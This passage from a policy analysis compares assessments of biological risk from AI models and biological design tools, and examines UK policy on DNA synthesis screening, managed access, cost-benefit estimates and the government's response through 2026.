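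Any fixed list will also go out of date. In its spring 2026 review, NTI found "steady, incremental progress" in biological tools, including better protein design. RAND is therefore building a continuously updated successor, the Risk Index Observatory. It plans to use automated searches to find new tools and a language model to help sort them before experts review the important ones. RAND will publish summaries and share the detailed assessments with trusted governments. A separate calculator will let developers estimate the risk of their own tools, but RAND says it won't be a safety certificate.

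### AI-designed viruses

The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, published a more reassuring assessment of biological tools in 2025. *AI-Enabled Biological Design and the Risks of Synthetic Biology* (2026) summarises its main findings. AI could already design individual molecules, including toxins, but no available tool could design a working new virus from scratch. The Academies thought the data needed for this did not exist, because a virus's ability to spread and cause disease depends on many interactions that scientists don't understand well enough.

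Researchers have since used AI models trained on biological data to generate the genome of a significantly modified virus that infects bacteria, not people. The 2026 International AI Safety Report treats this as the first AI design on the scale of a whole genome.

That result weakens the Academies' broad statement about viruses, but it weakens their conclusion about pandemics much less. Designing a virus that infects bacteria is far simpler than designing one that spreads between people and survives their immune systems. The researchers also had to make and test their designs. Still, the capability arrived soon after a panel of experts had judged it out of reach, which is a reason to be wary of confident statements about what biological tools cannot do.

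### Why the assessments differ

The sceptical position here is that of Aidan Peppin and colleagues, in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*.

| Assessment | LLMs | Biological tools | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLTR (2024 and 2025) | Most help goes to people who already have some skill | 13 of 57 leading tools are of high concern | LLM misuse was a concern for the two years to mid-2026; mirror life and autonomous AI come later |
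| International AI Safety Report (2026) | Leading models match or beat experts on relevant tests | Many high-risk tools are open and few tools have safeguards | Concerns became more concrete during 2025 |
| US National Academies (2025) | Not the main subject | Can design simple molecules but not a pandemic virus | Act when specific capabilities appear |
| Peppin and colleagues | No immediate risk | No immediate risk | Better research should come first |

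The Federation of American Scientists is harder to place in the table. FAS (2026) includes a paper by Oliver Stephenson on ways to reduce the risks and another by Yong-Bee Lim on how experts frame them.

Some of the disagreement is about facts, largely because the assessments were written at different times. Peppin and colleagues wrote before the large laboratory trial and before models beat every expert on the virology test, so their verdict on LLMs is now a poor description of what the models know. Their criticism that the research was immature has held up better, since the field still relies heavily on one large trial of novices.

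The assessments also address different threats. The National Academies mainly asked whether AI could design a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. In its 2024 report, CLTR was more concerned that AI would help a moderately capable group do something that others had already done. The two conclusions are compatible. The Global Risk Index, by contrast, rates the tools without estimating how likely any particular group is to use them.

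The assessments disagree most about how much evidence should prompt action. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* rejects waiting for a biological attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. Peppin and colleagues put more of the burden of proof on people who claim that the risk is real. Both sides can cite the laboratory trial, because its main result shows no uplift but its uncertainty range includes a doubling of success.

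The companies' standard seems reasonable for chatbot filters, which have little effect on most users. It is harder to justify for broad restrictions on biological tools, which many scientists need and which are often already public. The National Academies' "if-then" approach is a possible compromise, in which governments decide in advance which new capabilities would lead to which restrictions. It would work only if someone checked the tools often enough to notice new capabilities.

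## Screening, access controls and the UK government's response

CLTR had already asked the UK government to review biological tools regularly, in a 2024 proposal by Smith and colleagues. Its other main proposal is for companies to screen DNA orders, so that dangerous material stays hard to get even if dangerous knowledge becomes easier to find.

In an interview on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Fady discusses managed access, customer checks and DNA screening as ways to reduce risk. Each measure protects a different barrier to misuse.

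| Measure | Barrier it should keep in place | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Managed access to biological tools | Getting hold of specialised design ability | Tools that anyone can already download |
| Technical safeguards inside a tool | Using the tool for a dangerous purpose | Tools that users can alter |
| Customer checks | Buying DNA without a legitimate reason | Dishonest people with genuine credentials |
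| Sequence screening | Buying DNA linked to known dangers | Unfamiliar sequences |

### The 2024 recommendations

Smith and colleagues made three recommendations:

1. The AI Safety Institute (AISI), since renamed the AI Security Institute, should regularly assess the risks from biological tools by reviewing the scientific literature and consulting experts. DSIT should lead the design of the process.
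2. AISI and UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder, should pay for and carry out research into technical safeguards.
3. DSIT should write guidelines for responsible development. It should ask developers to follow them voluntarily at first, while looking into other ways to encourage compliance.

None of this would have restricted anyone immediately. Smith and colleagues thought nobody yet understood the risks or remedies well enough to write suitable regulation, and they didn't want to hold back the many scientists who use these tools for good purposes.

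The first recommendation was unusual because AISI was already testing general AI models directly, with automated questions and by having experts try to get harmful information out of them. Smith and colleagues explained in their companion piece that it would be hard to do the same for biological tools because they do very different jobs. A test of whether a protein design tool can produce toxins, for example, would be useless for a tool that assembles genomes. Each test would also need people with the right specialist skills.

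Choosing which tools to test would be difficult too. A few companies build the leading general models, but many universities and businesses build leading biological tools, some with little computing power. A rule based on computing power could easily miss tools like AlphaFold 2, which took only about 3 × 10²¹ calculations to train. No one knew which step in making a weapon was the main bottleneck, and therefore which tools mattered most.

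Testing can also create a hazard. To find out whether a tool can help with a dangerous task, testers may have to work out how to do the task, and someone else could then learn how from their test.

Smith and colleagues wanted a broad review to pick out the riskiest categories of tools first. If the literature left important questions open, experts could then test tools in those categories directly, by hand, and turn what they learned into automated tests for later tools.

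This order was sensible in 2024, though a literature review can only find abilities that somebody has published. The argument about hazardous tests still holds, but the one about specialist skill is weaker now that AI agents can run several biological tools themselves. In the end, CLTR and RAND did much of the reviewing themselves, through the Global Risk Index.

### Managed access

Under managed access, a vaccine researcher might have to prove their identity and purpose before a tool's developer unlocked the function that predicts how a virus might escape immunity. Smith and colleagues wanted the government to study this and other safeguards, including tools that refuse requests about pathogens with high pandemic risk.

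Managed access works best when a tool runs on the developer's own computers, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy. Most of the tools the Global Risk Index rated Red are fully open source. General AI models have the same problem, and Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* predicts that some developers will release LLMs with no safeguards. Managed access is therefore more promising for future tools than for existing ones, and CLTR's case for screening DNA orders doesn't depend on it.

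### Checks on DNA orders

*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, by the US think tank IFP, argues that almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen relies on synthetic DNA or RNA. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. In 2002, scientists spent $300,000 making one viral genome from scratch, and IFP estimates the materials would now cost less than $1,000.

Sequence screening compares an order with the genetic sequences of regulated pathogens. Screening alone can't establish whether an order is legitimate, because legitimate research often needs sequences from dangerous organisms. A vaccine company and a would-be attacker might order the same sequence, so the seller also has to find out who the customer is and why they want it.

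After their October 2023 workshop for DSIT, Nelson and Rose proposed reaching compulsory screening in four stages. The government would first publish guidance, then provide shared resources such as databases for screening and for reporting suspicious orders. Next, it would support performance standards and realistic tests of screening tools. Finally, it would make screening a legal duty, with financial incentives to help companies comply.

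DSIT published voluntary guidance on 8 October 2024. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes it as similar to its American counterpart. Under the UK guidance, customers should tell the seller when an order contains a sequence of concern and explain why they need it. Sellers should verify the customer's identity for every order, ask for updated details every 18 months and, for some organisms, ask for proof that the customer has legal permission. The guidance also refers to binding law, including an anti-terrorism act whose list of dangerous pathogens and toxins covers some synthetic genetic material.

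Voluntary screening has a weakness in that the company pays for checks that benefit everyone. Fady's interview has a ten-minute segment on incentives and "infohazards", meaning information that could help someone cause harm. A published list of everything that triggers an alarm, for instance, would help honest companies but might also help an attacker.

Another six-minute segment covers liability and mandates. Liability would make a company pay if a sale led to harm, giving it a reason to be careful. But a pandemic could cost far more than any DNA company is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit may not be enough. A mandate would apply before anything went wrong. The notes don't record which Fady prefers, but CLTR favours a mandate in its economic analysis, and he was first author of the annexes.

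### Costs and benefits

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, soon used CLTR's December 2025 analysis to argue for a similar law in the United States. According to *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026), CLTR followed the standard government method for such studies and estimated that every £1 spent on compulsory screening would bring £3.50 in security benefits by making pandemics, toxin releases and other biological incidents less likely. The rule would apply to orders of more than 50 base pairs, the units of DNA length. The paper reports that a mandate was good value under most reasonable assumptions.

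RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) is a separate study with its own figures. It compares three options over ten years and shows how the choice of policy affects the result.

| Option for the EU | How it would work | Average net benefit per year |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Guidance or a code of conduct | €193 million |
| Conditional | Researchers with EU funding must buy from companies that screen | €1.1 billion |
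| Mandatory | The law applies to all sellers and professional users | €4.6 billion |

RAND estimates that the mandatory option would bring €6 in benefits for every €1 spent. Its figures imply costs of roughly €0.9 billion a year. The mandatory option does so much better than the others because a buyer turned away by one seller would have few other sellers to try.

Besides the cost of the checks themselves, RAND counted "research loss", the value of legitimate work that screening would delay, alter, prevent or push abroad. It assumed that checking the customer behind a flagged order would cost €100, which may be too high, since some companies put the cost at $20. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a much lower figure of £0.95 per order, averaged over all orders above 200 base pairs. The €100 and £0.95 figures would be consistent if companies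 flagged about one order in a hundred.

The benefits are much harder to estimate. They roughly equal the chance of an incident, times the share of that chance that screening removes, times the damage. Suppose screening costs £10 million a year and a serious outbreak would cost £100 billion. Screening would pay for itself if it cut the annual chance of an outbreak by 1 in 10,000. To return £3.50 per £1, it would have to cut the chance by 3.5 in 10,000. We can't tell from history which of those numbers is closer to the truth.

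Hovde and colleagues don't report what probability of an attack CLTR assumed, but the estimated return of £3.50 per £1 shows how much room for error there is. If CLTR overestimated the chance of incidents by a factor of 3.5 and got everything else right, screening would only break even. If it overestimated by a factor of ten, each £1 would return 35p. An error of that size is quite possible for something that has happened so rarely. Overestimating only the chance of deliberate attacks would reduce the return less, because some of the benefit comes from preventing accidents.

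The return could also be higher than estimated. If AI doubled the chance of an incident and nothing else changed, it would rise to £7. So the economic case for screening is stronger if CLTR is right that barriers are falling, though it doesn't depend entirely on AI.

RAND found that its results were sensitive to how well screening works, how many people comply and the cost of research delays. Even so, the EU would have to lose far more research than RAND expected before a mandate did more harm than good. The case for a UK mandate looks good on these numbers, mainly because screening is cheap compared with the damage it might prevent, but the exact ratio of benefits to costs is much less certain.

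### How the government responded

DSIT invited CLTR to present the analysis in January 2026 to its officials and to members of the Engineering Biology Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel. On 28 January a member of the House of Lords asked what assessment the government had made of the analysis.

Lord Vallance answered on 11 February. He agreed that synthetic nucleic acids were a "core building block" of the UK's bioeconomy and pointed to the voluntary guidance, according to the text on Parallel Parliament. DSIT was still monitoring how many organisations followed the guidance and how well it worked. He didn't commit to a mandate or say whether the government accepted CLTR's figures.

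The government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report published on 14 July, records that officials had surveyed organisations about their use of the guidance and would decide over the next 12 months whether to make it statutory. They would also look at options for legislation on biological risks from AI, to follow "as soon as parliamentary time allows". In August, *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026), in the Singapore newspaper Berita Harian, reported that the government was considering a law that might require checks on both customers and orders.

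The July plan went only as far as considering a law, and the Starmer government, which published it, has since left office. The next large announcement came in October, when the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) set out plans for an independent non-profit with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly in computing and access to their models. The lab will first work on detecting biological threats early and developing vaccines and treatments faster. This should help if someone gets past screening and access controls, but it won't prevent anyone from buying DNA.

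The government has clearly heard CLTR's views. CLTR ran a workshop for DSIT a year before the guidance came out, Rose gave evidence to a Lords committee, and Vallance chairs the advisory panel on which CLTR sits. The government has also begun to follow the sequence Nelson and Rose proposed, with guidance first and a possible legal duty later.

It is much harder to show that CLTR changed what the government did. The United States already had similar guidance, and the EU was working on its own mandate. The July report's section on screening doesn't mention CLTR. On the 2024 recommendations, AISI publishes regular reports on what leading general models can do in biology, but the July report lists no guidelines for developers of biological tools among its work on responsible innovation. CLTR may have influenced the timing or details of UK policy, but the public record establishes only that ministers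 and officials consulted CLTR.

### Objections to compulsory screening

Companies that sell DNA already compete fiercely on price. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* warns that companies that screen are finding it harder to match those that don't, as DNA gets cheaper and labour gets more expensive. Wider screening could make this worse. Hovde and colleagues reply that a mandate would put domestic competitors under the same rules, and that free screening software is available. Most of the remaining expense is paying skilled people to review doubtful orders. Nearly all the companies and scientists they interviewed said the biggest burden was not knowing how much screening was enough, which a clear legal standard would fix.

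Those interviews may not be representative, and a small company would still feel the cost more than a large one. The shared databases and financial incentives that Nelson and Rose proposed would help with this.

A stricter UK law might also send customers to cheaper suppliers abroad. One response is to make the rule a condition of public research funding, so that it applies wherever the supplier is based. The United States announced such a policy on 5 November 2026. According to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, researchers with federal funding will have to buy from approved suppliers, and the policy will take effect in stages over 340 days. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NTI calls on Congress to close the gap the policy leaves for buyers without federal funding.

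Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign companies may start screening anyway to keep their American customers. The UK would have less influence alone, because the American industry has about 55% of the world market. It would gain from acting alongside the US and the EU, and British officials have already held technical talks with the EU on screening. But Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that many suppliers, particularly in poorer countries, have no explicit duty to screen. A determined attacker could look for one of these suppliers. A UK mandate would be better at stopping people who are less persistent or have fewer contacts.

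Laboratories can make their own DNA with benchtop synthesis machines, which could eventually let them bypass the sellers altogether. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* found that the machines could make only sequences shorter than 120 base pairs and were not yet a realistic substitute for commercial suppliers, though it predicted that advances would change that. The UK guidance already covers manufacturers of these machines. The new American policy covers the purchase of new ones, but Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many already in use. Manufacturers may offer to replace them or buy them back, but they don't have to. The UK would face the same problem if it waited until the machines were common before making rules.

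Biological tools might also design dangerous sequences that screening software does not recognise. Customer checks are the main defence, because a seller can refuse a buyer who has no credible reason for an order, even if the software does not flag it. Developers can also update the software, and the realistic tests in Nelson and Rose's third stage would show them where it needs work.

Gronvall objects more broadly that people can modify DNA in many ways without ordering it from scratch. She supports screening but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in any pandemic, whether or not someone caused it.
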